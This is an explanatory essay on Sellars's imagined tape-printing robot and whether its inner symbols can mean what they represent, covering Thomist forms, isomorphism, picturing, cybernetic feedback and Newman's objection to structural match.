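# Can a Robot's Internal Symbols Mean What They Represent? Sellars's Robot, Structural Match and Two Ways of Describing a Machine

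## What was Sellars asking, and where did the question come from?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A thought about lightning has this property, and so do the sentence "There was lightning over the harbour last night" and a sailor's hope that the storm will pass. A puddle left by the storm lacks it, because the puddle is not about the storm. Intentionality is puzzling because the thing thought about can be far away, long gone or unreal. People can think about the Roman Republic, next Tuesday and dragons, but they cannot touch any of them. It is therefore hard to see how aboutness could be a physical relation like touching, or how a brain, or anything else made only of matter, could have it. Some philosophers concluded that no material thing could.

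Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), the son of the philosopher Roy Wood Sellars, taught at Yale from 1958 and at Pittsburgh from 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he was a thoroughgoing nominalist, who held that there are no abstract entities, such as natures or properties, over and above particular things. He was just as firm in treating science as the authority on what the world contains.

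In 1960 Sellars gave a lecture called "Being and Being Known", which the American Catholic Philosophical Association printed in its Proceedings. He took up the old question of what a mind has in common with the thing it knows, and addressed it partly by imagining a robot that records its surroundings on a tape. Sellars returned to the question in many publications, but the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Szubka considers this lecture his most concise treatment of it.

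### One form in two places

Thomists, the followers of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, hold that a knower and the thing known share a form. In Aquinas's vocabulary, which he took from Aristotle, a form makes a thing the kind of thing it is or gives it some quality, and matter is the stuff that has the form. A brass triangle and a wooden triangle have the same form but are made of different matter.

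Suppose someone looks at a triangular brass plate. The form of triangularity in the brass makes it triangular. The person's sense of sight takes on this form but none of the brass, so the Thomist describes the form as present in the sense "in the immaterial mode". The intellect then works on what the senses supply, setting aside the size, colour and position of this particular plate and keeping what belongs to any triangle. Thomists call this step abstraction. It yields a nature that informs the intellect and so enables it to think about triangles, which Thomists call the mental word. Sellars was also willing to speak of a "sensible word", meaning the form as the senses have it, according to the blogger shanewagoner97 (2023) in *A Summary Of "Being And Being Known" by Wilfred Sellars*, a point-by-point guide to the lecture.

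The doctrine is attractive because it offers an explanation of why a thought is about triangles and not squares. According to the Thomist, the very nature found in triangles is present in the thinker, so nothing else is needed to connect the thought to triangles.

The argument for an immaterial intellect starts from the fact that brass becomes triangular when it takes on triangularity, while an intellect does not. If the form is the same in both, they must differ in how they have it, so Thomists distinguish a material mode of having a form from an immaterial one. To reach a conclusion about the intellect itself, Aquinas relied on the principle that a thing receives whatever it receives in its own manner. Matter can have triangularity only as the shape of a particular object, but the intellect has it as what all triangles share, so Aquinas concluded that the intellect contains no matter.

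The argument depends heavily on generality. Aquinas thought that sight requires a bodily organ even though it also receives forms without their matter, so immaterial reception cannot have been enough by itself. The argument also requires its first assumption, that one and the same form is in the brass and in the mind, which Sellars challenged. According to shanewagoner97, Sellars thought the doctrine worth examining because central Thomist claims, including the immateriality of the intellect, rest on this understanding of how knower and known correspond.

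### Why thoughts cannot differ only in their objects

A simpler view than Sellars's does without forms. It holds that thinking is a single kind of act, and that a thought of lightning differs from a thought of thunder only because one is directed at lightning and the other at thunder, just as a torch beam is the same whether it falls on a cat or a chair. Sellars found this view in Descartes and in the early British and American realists of the twentieth century. He thought they all told acts of the intellect apart by what the acts are related to and gave the acts no distinguishing character of their own.

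Sellars believed that this led to unacceptable consequences, and two are easy to see. If a thought of a dragon differs from a thought of a unicorn only in its object, the philosopher must give both objects some kind of being that falls short of existence. The view also makes it hard to explain how thoughts affect behaviour. A person who thinks that thunder is coming covers her ears, while a person who thinks that lunch is coming does not. If the two acts of thought are exactly alike in themselves, nothing inside either person accounts for the different behaviour.

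So Sellars preferred the view that acts of thought differ in themselves, and that these inner differences correspond systematically to differences in what the thoughts are about. He considered the doctrine of the mental word the most serious theory of this kind, which partly explains why he treated Thomism so respectfully even though he had no use for immaterial intellects. Carl Sachs (2022), in *A cybernetic theory of persons*, gives two more reasons. Sellars thought that philosophers since Descartes had overlooked insights in the Aristotelian tradition, and he believed that the case for his own position depended on its place in the history of the argument.

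### Two forms and a pairing

Sellars kept the Thomist idea that mind and world match. He dropped the idea that the match consists in one form existing in two modes, and he put isomorphism in its place, a notion that he borrowed, as John O'Callaghan (2014), in *The Identity of Knower and Known*, points out, from modern set theory. Two systems are isomorphic when one can pair off their items one to one in a way that preserves chosen relations among them. Call the pairing f, and let R be a relation in one system and S its counterpart in the other. Then for any items a and b of the first system,

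R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

Under this definition, an item need not resemble its partner, and R need not be the same relation as S. For example, the heights of a mercury column can be paired with temperatures so that a taller column always goes with a higher temperature, even though height and temperature are different kinds of quantity.

Sellars applied the idea to sensation before he applied it to thought. Orange lies between red and yellow in the order of resemblance among colours, and the sensation that orange things cause has the corresponding place in an order of resemblance among sensations. A tomato is red, but the sensation it causes is "red" only in the derivative sense that it is of the kind red things typically cause. According to an essay on Sellars in Glass Bead, the same is true of shape, since the sense impression of a red rectangle is, strictly speaking, neither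 red nor rectangular. Sellars therefore finds two different forms and one word that people use in two senses, whereas the Thomist finds one form in two modes.

On this account, things cause sensations, and the structure of sensations matches the structure of their causes, but a sensation does not have to be about anything. This is a problem for the Thomist theory of abstraction, which needs the senses to have their own intentionality for the intellect to build on. Sellars argued less than one might expect for his account of sensation against the Thomist one. He mostly drew out its consequences, and added that theories of abstraction have a separate problem with logical words such as "not" and "or". One can see a triangle, but it is hard to say what one would have to see to abstract "or" from it.

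He then made a parallel proposal about thought. Mental words are "words" in a sense derived from the ordinary sense used for speech and writing, and causal relations create an isomorphism between them and objects in the world. shanewagoner97 reads him as holding that this isomorphism is necessary for intentionality in thought.

If the nature of triangles is literally present in the thinker, it is no accident that the thought is about triangles. If there are instead two forms and a pairing between them, we must explain which pairing counts and why such a match has anything to do with thinking. A mercury column, for example, matches the temperature but has no thoughts about it. Sellars accepted part of this. According to O'Callaghan, the part of the old identity of form that Sellars keeps is non-intentional, and he confines all questions of meaning and truth to a separate realm. John McDowell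 later sided with Aquinas against Sellars on that separation, and O'Callaghan finds difficulties in both positions.

### The real order and the order of signification

Sellars called the two realms the real order and the order of signification (he also spoke of the logical order). In the real order, the word "lightning" in a printed book is a row of nine ink shapes with a certain width and chemical composition, which a press put there on a certain day. In the order of signification, it is an English noun that means what "éclair" means in French. Both descriptions are of the same ink. Sachs stresses that the distinction is between two ways of thinking about what the mind does, not between two departments of the mind.

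Each of the two orders has its own sort of claim. Someone who claims that certain marks or brain states are isomorphic with the surroundings treats the marks as if they had no meaning and relates them to objects. Sellars called this factual match picturing. Someone who states what a mark means treats it as meaningful and relates it to an expression in the speaker's own language. Sellars called this signifying. He took the sentence "'Éclair' means lightning" to connect a French word with an English one through the role that each plays in its language, whereas most people would take it to connect the French word with flashes in the sky.

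Sellars used this distinction to diagnose the Thomist doctrine. Philosophers took statements of meaning to report a relation in the real order between an intellect and what it thinks about. No ordinary relation in nature seemed to fit, so they posited an extraordinary one, in which immaterial natures inform the intellect. Sachs describes the idea of immaterial natures as the product of this confusion between the orders. But a Thomist can fairly reply that the extraordinary relation was meant to explain how thought reaches the world, and that Sellars needs an explanation of his own. He had to show that an ordinary material thing could picture its surroundings, and that one could also speak of its states as having meaning.

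### Maps and feedback

Sellars had been working on a version of this problem for about a decade. In "Language, Rules, and Behavior", an essay for a volume honouring the American pragmatist John Dewey, he asked what an adequate psychology of reasoning would look like. He opposed philosophers who held that the mind grasps universals and other abstract entities simply by noticing them. In Sachs's reconstruction, one of Sellars's objections is that this account is circular. A person must already have the concept of a triangle to notice something as a triangle, so noticing cannot be the source of the concept.

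His alternative begins with animals, much of whose behaviour is "tied" to their environment by learned habits of response. Human beings also use symbols according to rules, for instance in mathematics or in reasoning about what would have happened if things had gone differently, and this activity is much less tied to what is in front of them. Sellars insisted that the two kinds of behaviour must mesh. If symbols had no connection with habits of response, they would have no causal connection with perception or action, and a person could neither learn them from others nor use them to get anything done. He inferred that some events inside the organism "must function as symbols in both senses", tied and free. Sachs calls these hinge events. They anticipate the treatment of the word "lightning" above, where one item belongs to a causal system under one description and to a system of rules under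 another.

For the animal half of his account, Sellars drew on the psychologist Edward Tolman, whose paper "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" came out in 1948. Many psychologists then explained learning in animals entirely by rewards that strengthen associations between a stimulus and a response. Tolman and his students ran rats through mazes and found behaviour that did not fit this explanation. In one experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths, and the path the rats chose most often led toward the place where the food had been. A rat that had learned only a chain of turns would have had no reason to prefer that path. Tolman concluded that animals have something like a map of their environment, which they test against experience and revise.

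Neither Tolman nor, in 1949, Sellars had an account of the machinery that would build and revise such a map. Sachs argues that Sellars found one in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field after the Greek word for steersman and published its founding book in 1948. Its main idea is feedback. A helmsman compares the ship's heading with the intended course and uses the difference to decide how far to turn the wheel. The ship responds, the difference shrinks, and the helmsman compares again. A guided missile does the same without a helmsman. Wiener thought the nervous system also works this way, with signals going out to the muscles, the muscles changing something, and the change coming back in through the sense organs.

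There is good evidence that Sellars had cybernetics in mind. He owned a copy of Wiener's book. He introduced his robot alongside computing machines and guided missiles, which were stock examples in the cybernetics literature, and near the end of the lecture he credited recent cybernetic theory with beginning to show how "cerebral patterns and dispositions picture the world". Sachs goes further and interprets picturing as the updating of inner states through feedback, a reading Sachs presents as somewhat novel. Sellars wrote that the robot achieves an ever more adequate adjustment to its environment, which fits this interpretation but does not prove it.

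A robot was a shrewd choice for an audience of Thomists because nobody supposes that a machine receives forms in an immaterial mode, and an engineer can trace every pattern on its tape to a cause. If Sellars could show that such patterns picture the robot's surroundings, and that it also makes sense to say that one of them means lightning, he would have both of the things that the mental word was supposed to provide, without an immaterial intellect. He was therefore using the robot to ask whether something made entirely of matter can have inner states that match the world and also mean something and, if so, how the match relates to the meaning.

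## What does the robot do, step by step?

Sellars called his machine an "anthropoid robot of the future" and described it in a few paragraphs. It moves about under its own power, senses its surroundings, and carries a tape on which it prints patterns it can read back. *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy* (Koons and Sachs, 2022) quotes the passages on how the robot reasons and acts, and Sachs quotes the one on how it senses and learns. Sachs suggests such a machine might be only a few generations of Mars rovers away, so Sellars was imagining advanced engineering.

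### From echo to action

The robot sends out high-frequency radiation, and the things around it reflect some of it back, as in radar. A nearby wall returns an echo sooner than a distant one, so the returning signal depends on the layout of the surroundings. The robot's own body also reflects the radiation, which is useful because a robot that recorded everything except its own position could not work out which events were about to affect it.

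The returning signals cause the robot to print "sentences" on the tape. Sellars's main example, "lightning at p, t", gives a kind of event, a place and a time. Koons and Sachs think the time matters as much as the place, because Sellars wanted to explain how the robot acts, and action takes time. Someone who wants to light a match has to represent that the striking comes before the flame, which a map of where everything is would not include.

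The robot also scans the tape, and what is already on it can cause the robot to print more. A seismograph draws a line on a roll of paper but cannot read it, so erasing yesterday's line would not change what the needle draws today.

Some of the robot's moves from old sentences to new ones are logical or mathematical. For example, it could subtract one recorded time from another to get the delay between two events. Sellars then added inductive moves. Suppose the tape contains several pairs of sentences of the form

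lightning at p, t; thunder at p + Δp, t + Δt

where Δp is a fixed distance and direction and Δt is a fixed delay. Suppose also that it contains no pair in which lightning goes with "peace" at that distance and delay. The robot then prints a generalisation, "whenever lightning at p, t; thunder at p + Δp, t + Δt". If it later prints a pair of observations that conflicts with the generalisation, its wiring makes it cancel the generalisation.

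Sellars connected the robot's sentences to its behaviour by wiring in resolutions of the form "Whenever I am in circumstances C, I shall do A". When the tape shows that the robot is in C, the robot prints "I shall now do A", and printing this makes it do A. Sellars called such a sequence a "practical syllogism", a traditional name for reasoning that ends in an action or a decision to act. For example, a person reasons this way when she has resolved to take an umbrella whenever it rains, sees that it is raining, and picks up her umbrella.

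The robot's design includes a mechanical counterpart for each of the three kinds of move that speakers make in Sellars's view of human language. *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (Akagi, 2009) describes these moves. Speakers go from something outside language to a sentence, as when someone sees a tomato and says that it is red. They go from one sentence to another by inference. They also go from a sentence to something outside language, as when someone says "I'll get the door" and gets it.

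### A thunderstorm on the tape

In this illustration, the lightning and thunder come from Sellars, but the times, places and resolution do not. The robot stands on a road three kilometres south of a hill, and sound takes about nine seconds to travel that far. Radar would not pick up thunder, so the robot also has a microphone. Its engineers have wired in the resolution "Whenever thunder is due where I am, I shall turn down my microphone" and set the robot to generalise from three matching pairs.

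| Time of printing | Tape entry | Engineer's report | Report in human terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:09 | "Lightning at the hill, 14:02:00; thunder at the road, 14:02:09" | A returning signal and then a sound make the printer stamp two patterns side by side. | It noticed lightning and then thunder. |
| 14:11 and 14:19 | Two more pairs with the same places and the same delay | The same kinds of signal make the printer stamp two more pairs. | It noticed the same thing twice more. |
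| 14:20:00 | "Whenever lightning at p, t; thunder 3 km south of p, 9 seconds after t" | The scanner finds three matching pairs and no conflicting pair, which triggers a new pattern. | It concluded that thunder follows lightning. |
| 14:30:00 | "Lightning at the hill, 14:30:00; I am at the road" | Returning signals make the printer stamp two patterns. | It saw lightning from the road. |
| 14:30:01 | "Thunder at the road, 14:30:09" | A logic circuit takes two patterns from the scanner and makes the printer stamp a third. | It expected thunder in eight seconds. |
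| 14:30:02 | "I shall now turn down my microphone" | The resolution and the latest entries trigger a pattern that switches on a motor. | It decided to turn down its microphone, and did so. |

The reasoning has a simple logical form. Write L(p, t) for lightning at p, t and T(p, t) for thunder at p, t. The generalisation is then

for all p and t: if L(p, t), then T(p + Δp, t + Δt)

with Δp equal to three kilometres south and Δt equal to nine seconds. The robot puts the hill in place of p and 14:30:00 in place of t, and obtains T(road, 14:30:09). The generalisation itself was a gamble, since three pairs do not guarantee a fourth. The step from the generalisation to the expected thunder is deductive, so if no thunder comes, either the generalisation or the report of lightning is false.

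Now suppose that lightning strikes the hill again at 14:41:00, and nine seconds later the microphone picks up nothing. The robot prints "peace at the road, 14:41:09" and cancels its generalisation. To do this, it needs wiring that treats "thunder" and "peace" as incompatible when they have the same place and time, because nothing in the shapes of the two marks makes them conflict. Sellars's rule lets the robot generalise if the tape contains no pair of lightning and peace, and it now contains one. Unless something erases that pair, the rule gives the robot no way to print the generalisation again, however many storms it records, whereas a person would suspect the microphone.

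### Why "observations" and "inferences" are in quotation marks

In the passage Sachs quotes, Sellars puts quotation marks around "observations", "inferences", "conduct", "resolutions" and even "body". He admits that he has been talking about the robot in human terms. In those terms, he adds, we would say that it knows more and more facts about what happened and where.

Sellars needed the quotation marks because he wanted to ask whether marks on a tape can mean anything. In the ordinary sense, a sentence already has a meaning, an observation is of something, and an inference can be defended or criticised. If Sellars had used the words in that sense, he would have assumed from the start that the robot's states had meaning, and a Thomist could have objected at once.

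Replacing the human terms shows how much they contribute. A "sentence" becomes a pattern on the tape. An "observation" becomes a pattern that the sensors cause, an "inference" becomes the production of one pattern by others, and a "resolution" becomes a pattern that helps to cause a movement. The whole run can still be described in these terms, and the result is roughly what the engineer reports. The English on the tape is more distracting than the human terms. People who read "lightning at the hill" almost inevitably take it to be about lightning, but the printer could use any distinctive mark instead. Akagi writes the robot's mark for lightning as "::", which readers are less likely to mistake for something that already has a meaning.

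Koons and Sachs use quotation marks for a similar reason when they write that "reliable differential responders" give "reports". Reliable differential responders, a term from the philosopher Robert Brandom, are things that regularly respond to a certain kind of circumstance by going into a certain kind of state. A thermometer is one, and so is a piece of iron, which rusts in water. Koons and Sachs put "reports" in quotation marks because they think reliable response is not enough for representation. On their view, a robot that only printed "lightning" after every flash would represent no more than the iron does. They think a state represents something only when it also leads to other inner states and to action, and Sellars gave his robot states that do both.

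### What Sellars took for granted

Sellars gave the robot a working wiring diagram without arguing that anyone could build such a robot. Its sensors can distinguish lightning from the beam of a lighthouse, and its clock keeps good time. It also pairs lightning with thunder, although a dog might have barked nine seconds after each of the three flashes. Sellars's rule covers what the robot does with such pairs, but not why it looks for those pairs and ignores others. The wiring therefore already contains much of what we would call good judgement in a human observer.

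The logical moves are ready-made too, but here Sellars had little choice. Koons and Sachs discuss a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, though they use it to criticise Sellars's account of practical reasoning, not his robot. If the inference from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido is a mammal" needs the further premise "If Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal", then by the same standard the inference from these two premises needs a third, which says that if both are true then Fido is a mammal. That inference would need a fourth premise, and so on without end. Koons and Sachs conclude that some inferences must be good without any premise that licenses them.

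Engineers who tried to put all of the robot's rules on its tape would have the same problem. To apply each printed rule, the robot would need another printed rule about how to apply it. So any robot that reasons with printed sentences must at some point simply react to certain patterns by printing others, without reading a rule for doing so from the tape.

These assumptions are mostly fair given Sellars's purpose. His Thomist audience doubted that a material thing could think, but had no reason to doubt that an engineer could build a radar set, a printer or an adding circuit. However, the assumptions don't explain why the robot's moves are good. A badly wired robot might print "peace at the road" whenever it had printed "lightning at the hill", and every step would still have a physical cause. Sellars's robot does better because its engineers knew which conclusions follow from which premises.

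### The robot as a feedback system

Sachs reads the robot as a feedback system, which an engineer can explain without using words like "decide". The surroundings affect the sensors, the sensors affect the tape, and the tape affects the motors. When the motors move the robot, they change what the sensors pick up next. The robot can also monitor its own movements, as the nervous system does in Wiener's description, because its radiation bounces off its own body. If the motor jams while the robot is turning down the microphone, the next scan can show the control still in its old position.

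Sachs's reading helps explain why Sellars expected the robot to achieve an "ever more adequate adjustment to its environment", which a longer tape would not guarantee. Koons and Sachs imagine a woman called Isabella in Urbana, Illinois, whose mental map puts Chicago to the south. She drives south and never reaches a point where she can think "I am in Chicago", so she has a practical reason to correct her map. Likewise, a robot that moves around and acts on its generalisations will run into cases that expose the false ones, whereas it might never meet an exception if it stayed beside one hill.

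The robot does not fit Wiener's account perfectly, however. Wiener's helmsman changes the ship's heading to match the intended course, whereas the robot corrects in the opposite direction, changing its record to match the world when the thunder fails to come. Sellars also gave the robot only particular resolutions and no overall goal, so it is unclear what its adjustment is supposed to be adequate for. Sachs points out that designers know what behaviour they want from a system and set up the feedback to produce it. Evolved animals' maps must improve without a designer.

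### From the robot to the rat

Two decades later, Sellars extended the idea to animals in *Mental events* (1981), an essay he wrote for a 1980 symposium of the American Philosophical Association. The essay is about what he called representational systems. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellars' Theorie mentaler Repräsentation aus Sicht der neueren Debatte*, traces this notion to Sellars's book *Naturalism and Ontology*, published shortly before the essay. Sachs thinks that Sellars had previously used cybernetics only as an analogy for living things, and now applied it to them directly. That may be a little too strong, since the 1960 lecture already ended with a remark about the brain.

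In the essay, Sellars held that a state of an animal represents something only if it belongs to a system of dispositions with which the animal maps itself in its surroundings and locates itself and its behaviour on those maps. Akagi finds two requirements for such a map. Its structure must resemble that of the place it maps, and it must be connected with the animal's other maps and movements so that together they form a strategy for finding the place. Sellars contrasted animals with paper maps, which he called "parasitical" because they depend on people to use them.

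Koons and Sachs illustrate the idea with a rabbit. When the rabbit runs to a landmark, it updates its position on its inner map. Where it goes next depends on that position and on its state. It heads for shelter if it is in danger and for a berry bush if it is hungry. The rabbit has no printer or tape, but it goes through much the same stages as the robot. The main difference is that hunger and danger set the rabbit's goals, whereas engineers set the robot's by wiring in its resolutions.

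Sellars also discussed a rat that has learned to jump at panels with triangles painted on them. The rat responds reliably to triangles, but Sellars denied that this gives it even a primitive concept of a triangle. For the rat's state to represent something as a triangle, the rat, like the robot, must also make inferences. It must tend to move from that state to another that represents the thing, in some primitive way, as three-sided or as having pointed edges.

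Sellars divided such inferences into two kinds, which he named after David Hume and Aristotle. In a Humean inference, an animal goes from "smoke here" to "fire nearby" because it has learned to associate them. An Aristotelian inference uses logical vocabulary, as in "If smoke anywhere, then fire nearby there". The philosopher O'Shea summarizes Aristotelian systems as having explicit counterparts of logical operators and of quantifiers (words like "all" and "some").

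The robot of 1960 is hard to classify as either kind of reasoner. It prints a sentence that begins with "whenever", which looks Aristotelian, whereas a rat that had lived through many storms would probably just flinch at the flash. Yet Koons and Sachs count robots among "primitive representers", and they expect more of an Aristotelian reasoner than sentences containing logical words. People can discuss whether an inference is good, and can require each other to defend it or take it back. A bird learns not to eat monarch butterflies by eating one and finding that it tastes bad, and no other bird tells it that it was wrong. The robot resembles the bird in this respect, because it gives up its generalisation about thunder only when its own tape contains a counterexample.

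## In what sense can a tape picture the world, and is such a match too easy to find?

After a few storms, the robot's tape holds a long record of flashes, thunderclaps and positions. Sellars thought that in this way the robot comes to contain an increasingly adequate picture of its environment. He added that this sense of "picture" must be explained "in terms of the logic of relations" (quoted in Sachs 2018, *In Defense of Picturing*). This logic deals with relations such as "earlier than" and "to the left of", and its notion of a structural match is isomorphism. If picturing is only isomorphism, Sellars has a problem, because anyone with enough freedom can find an isomorphism between almost any two collections of things.

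### Four events and four marks

Suppose that lightning, thunder, rain and hail arrive in that order, and that the tape the printer has stamped reads A, B, C, D from left to right. Let R be the relation "earlier than" among the events and R* the relation "to the left of" among the marks. A one-to-one pairing f of events with marks is an isomorphism if, for all events a and b, R(a, b) if and only if R*(f(a), f(b)).

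There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one pairings, and only one of them preserves the order. Lightning came before three events, so its mark must have three marks to its right, and only A does. Thunder came before two events, so its mark must be B, and the same reasoning gives C to rain and D to hail. Such a match is hard to get by luck. Marks assigned at random would have one chance in 24 of preserving the order, and with ten events the chance would be one in 3,628,800.

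This changes if the relation among the marks is open to choice. Take the scrambled pairing that gives lightning C, thunder A, rain D and hail B. It fails for "to the left of", since lightning came before thunder but C is not to the left of A. But one can define another relation, R*, by listing the pairs of marks that stand in it: C to A, C to D, C to B, A to D, A to B and D to B. The scrambled pairing is an isomorphism for R* because the list was made from that pairing. The same method works for all 24 pairings.

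| Marks for lightning, thunder, rain and hail | Pairs of events in the right order, from left to right | A relation for which the whole pairing passes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 | "to the left of" |
| A, C, B, D | 5 of 6 | a relation listed pair by pair |
| C, A, D, B | 3 of 6 | "darker than", if C has the most ink, then A, then D, then B |
| D, C, B, A | 0 of 6 | "to the right of" |

Even when the relation is fixed, more than one pairing may preserve it. Four people sitting around a square table, one on each side, have the same arrangement of neighbours as the four seasons. Eight of the 24 possible pairings of people with seasons preserve that arrangement, because the first person can be paired with any season and the others can follow in either direction.

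### Resemblance and looser matches

Isomorphic things need not be alike, as the mercury column and the temperature show. In *Sellars, Realism, and Kantian Thinking*, deVries (2012) says that people who expect Sellars's pictures to look like what they picture are returning to an "old and awful theory" of representation as resemblance. He was answering a critic who had compared Sellars's representations to a stick figure of a man. A fairly simple geometrical projection relates a stick figure to a man, but deVries calls the projection from language to the world "unimaginably complex".

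deVries also warns that a sequence of representations is not yet a representation of a sequence. He is discussing thoughts, but the robot's tape is a good illustration. At 14:30:01 the robot prints that thunder is due at the road at 14:30:09. If a bus passes at 14:30:05, the robot prints an entry for the bus, and that entry stands to the right of the one for thunder even though the bus comes first. So on Sellars's tape the relation that matches "earlier than" is not "to the left of" at all. It is a relation between the numerals in the entries, and position on the tape merely records when the printer was busy.

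Most useful records also match their objects more loosely than an isomorphism would. If the robot's clock counts only whole seconds, two flashes a tenth of a second apart can get the same time. The pairing is then many-to-one. Mathematicians call it a homomorphism if it still preserves the chosen relation in one direction, so that whenever flash a is no later than flash b, the numeral for a is no higher than the numeral for b. We can't infer from equal numerals that the flashes were simultaneous. The tape also leaves out nearly everything that happens, so a strict isomorphism could hold only between the tape and a selected part of the surroundings, in selected respects.

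Isomorphism is all or nothing, too. The pairing A, C, B, D keeps five of its six pairs in order, but it still fails, as does the pairing that keeps none. Sellars thought that pictures, like maps, could be more or less adequate, so he needed a graded measure, such as the share of relations that a pairing preserves. Paul Churchland, a philosopher of neuroscience who took up many of Sellars's ideas, emphasized this difference of degree. In Sachs's account, Churchland thinks that the standards for animal cognition resemble those for maps, which are more or less useful, rather than those for sentences, which are true or false.

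### Wittgenstein's gramophone and Sellars's wiring

Sellars took the word "picturing" from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). Wittgenstein had been thinking about a Paris law court that used dolls and toy vehicles to reconstruct a road accident. Each toy stood for something in the accident, and the arrangement of the toys showed how the real things were arranged. He proposed that sentences work in the same way. In the sentence "a is to the left of b", the names "a" and "b" stand in a relation on the page, and that relation can represent how a and b are arranged, so "being to the left" doesn't need a name of its own.

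In Wittgenstein's other example, a symphony, its score and the groove of a gramophone record share a structure, though they do not look or sound alike, and there are rules for getting from one to another. A musician can play the symphony from the score, and someone who knew the rule for the groove could write out the score from the record. Wittgenstein called such a rule a law or method of projection, as a geometer might call the rule that turns a globe into a flat map.

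For Wittgenstein, the method of projection was to think the sense of the sentence. Sellars could not use that, because the tape's picturing would then depend on someone thinking its sense. He kept the phrase but gave it a different meaning. In the passage that Koons and Sachs quote, he denies that the patterns picture anything merely by being patterns on a tape. The method of projection involves how the patterns are "added to, scanned, and responded to by the other components of the robot". He traces the robot's propensities to do these things to its wiring diagram. He then offers the wavy groove of a phonograph record as "a distant analogy", since the groove pictures music only given the procedures for cutting and playing records. The analogy is presumably distant because a record player only reproduces the music.

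An example shows what this adds to the bare definition. Suppose the tape has a 6 in the entry for the distance to the hill, and the hill is three kilometres away. If a 6 makes the motors carry the robot three kilometres, the entry is correct and the robot measures in half-kilometres. If a 6 makes them carry it six kilometres, the robot overshoots the hill. The mark and the hill are the same in both cases, and only the robot's response to the mark differs.

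Koons and Sachs suggest that Sellars could make Wittgenstein's idea concrete because he already had Tolman's concept of cognitive maps. On their reading, picturing is what a cognitive map does, and "picture" and "map" became almost interchangeable in Sellars's later work.

### From the tape to human speech

In "Truth and 'Correspondence'", which followed soon after the lecture, Sellars applied the idea to human language. Nobody has wired speakers to say "lightning" when lightning strikes, so something else must produce a regular connection between the noise and the flash. Sellars answered that "espousal of principles is reflected in uniformities of performance" (quoted in Klemick 2022, *Phenomenalism, Skepticism, and Sellars's Account of Intentionality*). Other things being equal, people who accept that they ought to respond to lightning in a certain way do respond that way. The rule concerns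 what people ought to do, but the regular behaviour it produces is an ordinary fact that an observer could record without understanding the language.

By *Science and Metaphysics* (1968), Sellars described picturing as a relation between two systems of relations. He also required that the pictured objects cause the picture, and he made picturing the basis of empirical truth at the lowest level. He insisted that a basic statement of fact is correct to assert because it is correct as a picture, not the reverse. deVries adds that, for Sellars, any language must picture the world in some way to have empirical meaning, so everyday talk pictures it too, though less finely than physics does.

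*Naturalism and Ontology* (1979) has the most developed examples. On a map, the size of the circle for Urbana shows the size of the town's population, and the circle's position shows the town's distance and direction from Chicago. The circle needs no label saying "is southwest of". Sellars thought that sentences could in principle work the same way. Koons and Sachs illustrate this with a red tomato on a brown table. The word "tomato" is in bold to show that the tomato is red, "table" is in italics to show that the table is brown, and "tomato" is directly above "table" to show that the tomato is on the table. The two words stand for the two objects, and nothing on the page has to stand for an abstract redness, which was much of the appeal for a nominalist.

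The theory had few supporters. Jay Rosenberg, one of its early defenders, gave it up for much of his career and returned to it only late in life. Several of Sellars's admirers thought he should have dropped it and kept his account of meaning.

### Newman's objection

The worry about the four marks has a classic source. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception gives us knowledge of the structure of the physical world but not of its intrinsic character. The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mind* in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. To say only that the world has a certain structure is to say that some relation arranges its parts in that pattern. But such a relation exists on any set with the right number of members. We can pair its members with those of the structure in any way we like, and say that two of them stand in relation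 R* whenever their partners stand in the structure's relation R. The claim about structure therefore tells us only that the world contains enough things. Russell wrote to Newman and accepted the criticism.

Applied to the robot, the objection is that four coats in a wardrobe match the storm as well as the four marks on the tape do. If we called the tape "structurally similar" to the storm without specifying which relations have to match, we would be claiming only that the two have the same number of parts.

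Sellars never claimed that we know only the structure of the world, so Newman's objection does not apply to him exactly. He can name the relations he means. But if the match depends on which relations someone chooses to name, it is as much a fact about that person as about the tape. That would defeat his purpose, because he wanted picturing to belong to the real order, where it needs no one's interpretation. He therefore needs something in the robot or its surroundings to select the relations.

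### Natural relations and causes

One way to restrict the choice is to admit only natural relations, those that figure in scientific accounts of how things behave, and to exclude relations made up by listing pairs. Newman considered such a restriction and thought that Russell could not adopt it, because saying which relations count requires knowing more than structure. Sellars can adopt it more easily. As a nominalist, he cannot say that some relations have a special status among abstract entities, but he can point out that the engineer mentions the numerals on the tape in explaining what the robot does and never has reason to mention a list such as "C to A, C to D".

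The restriction rules out most ways of matching the coats, but it doesn't settle which natural relation counts. "Darker than" is a legitimate physical relation, and for the ink in the table it favours a scrambled pairing. The restriction also doesn't single out the storm, because "to the left of" matches the order of any four successive events.

Requiring a causal connection rules out the breakfasts. Koons and Sachs imagine two columns of items, the As and the Bs, with relations inside each column but no causal links between them. One column can then be mapped onto the other in indefinitely many ways, and pairing A1 with B1 looks natural only because of the labels. They conclude that the isomorphism has to come from what the system does. Sellars's requirement that the objects bring about the picture has the same effect.

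But causes alone are not enough either. When the robot prints "Thunder at the road, 14:30:09", the thunder is still eight seconds away, so it cannot have caused the entry. If the entry pictures the coming thunder, this is because the robot has printed the same kind of mark in response to thunder before, and because its clock connects the numerals with times. The causal links must therefore attach to kinds of mark and to the coordinate system, which together determine each new entry's place in the projection.

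The marks on the tape also match more than one of their causes. Thunder shakes the microphone, which sends a pulse down a cable to set off the printer. Four thunderclaps produce four pulses in the same order. The pulses match the marks more reliably than the thunder does, because a loose cable can break the match between thunder and marks without breaking the one between pulses and marks. Nothing said so far explains why the tape is a picture of the weather and not of the pulses in the cable.

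### Goodman and the direction of likeness

Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), attacked the idea that a picture represents by resembling its subject. If a portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, he resembles it just as much, yet he does not represent it. Few things represent themselves, even though everything resembles itself. And a Constable painting of a castle looks more like other paintings than like the castle it represents.

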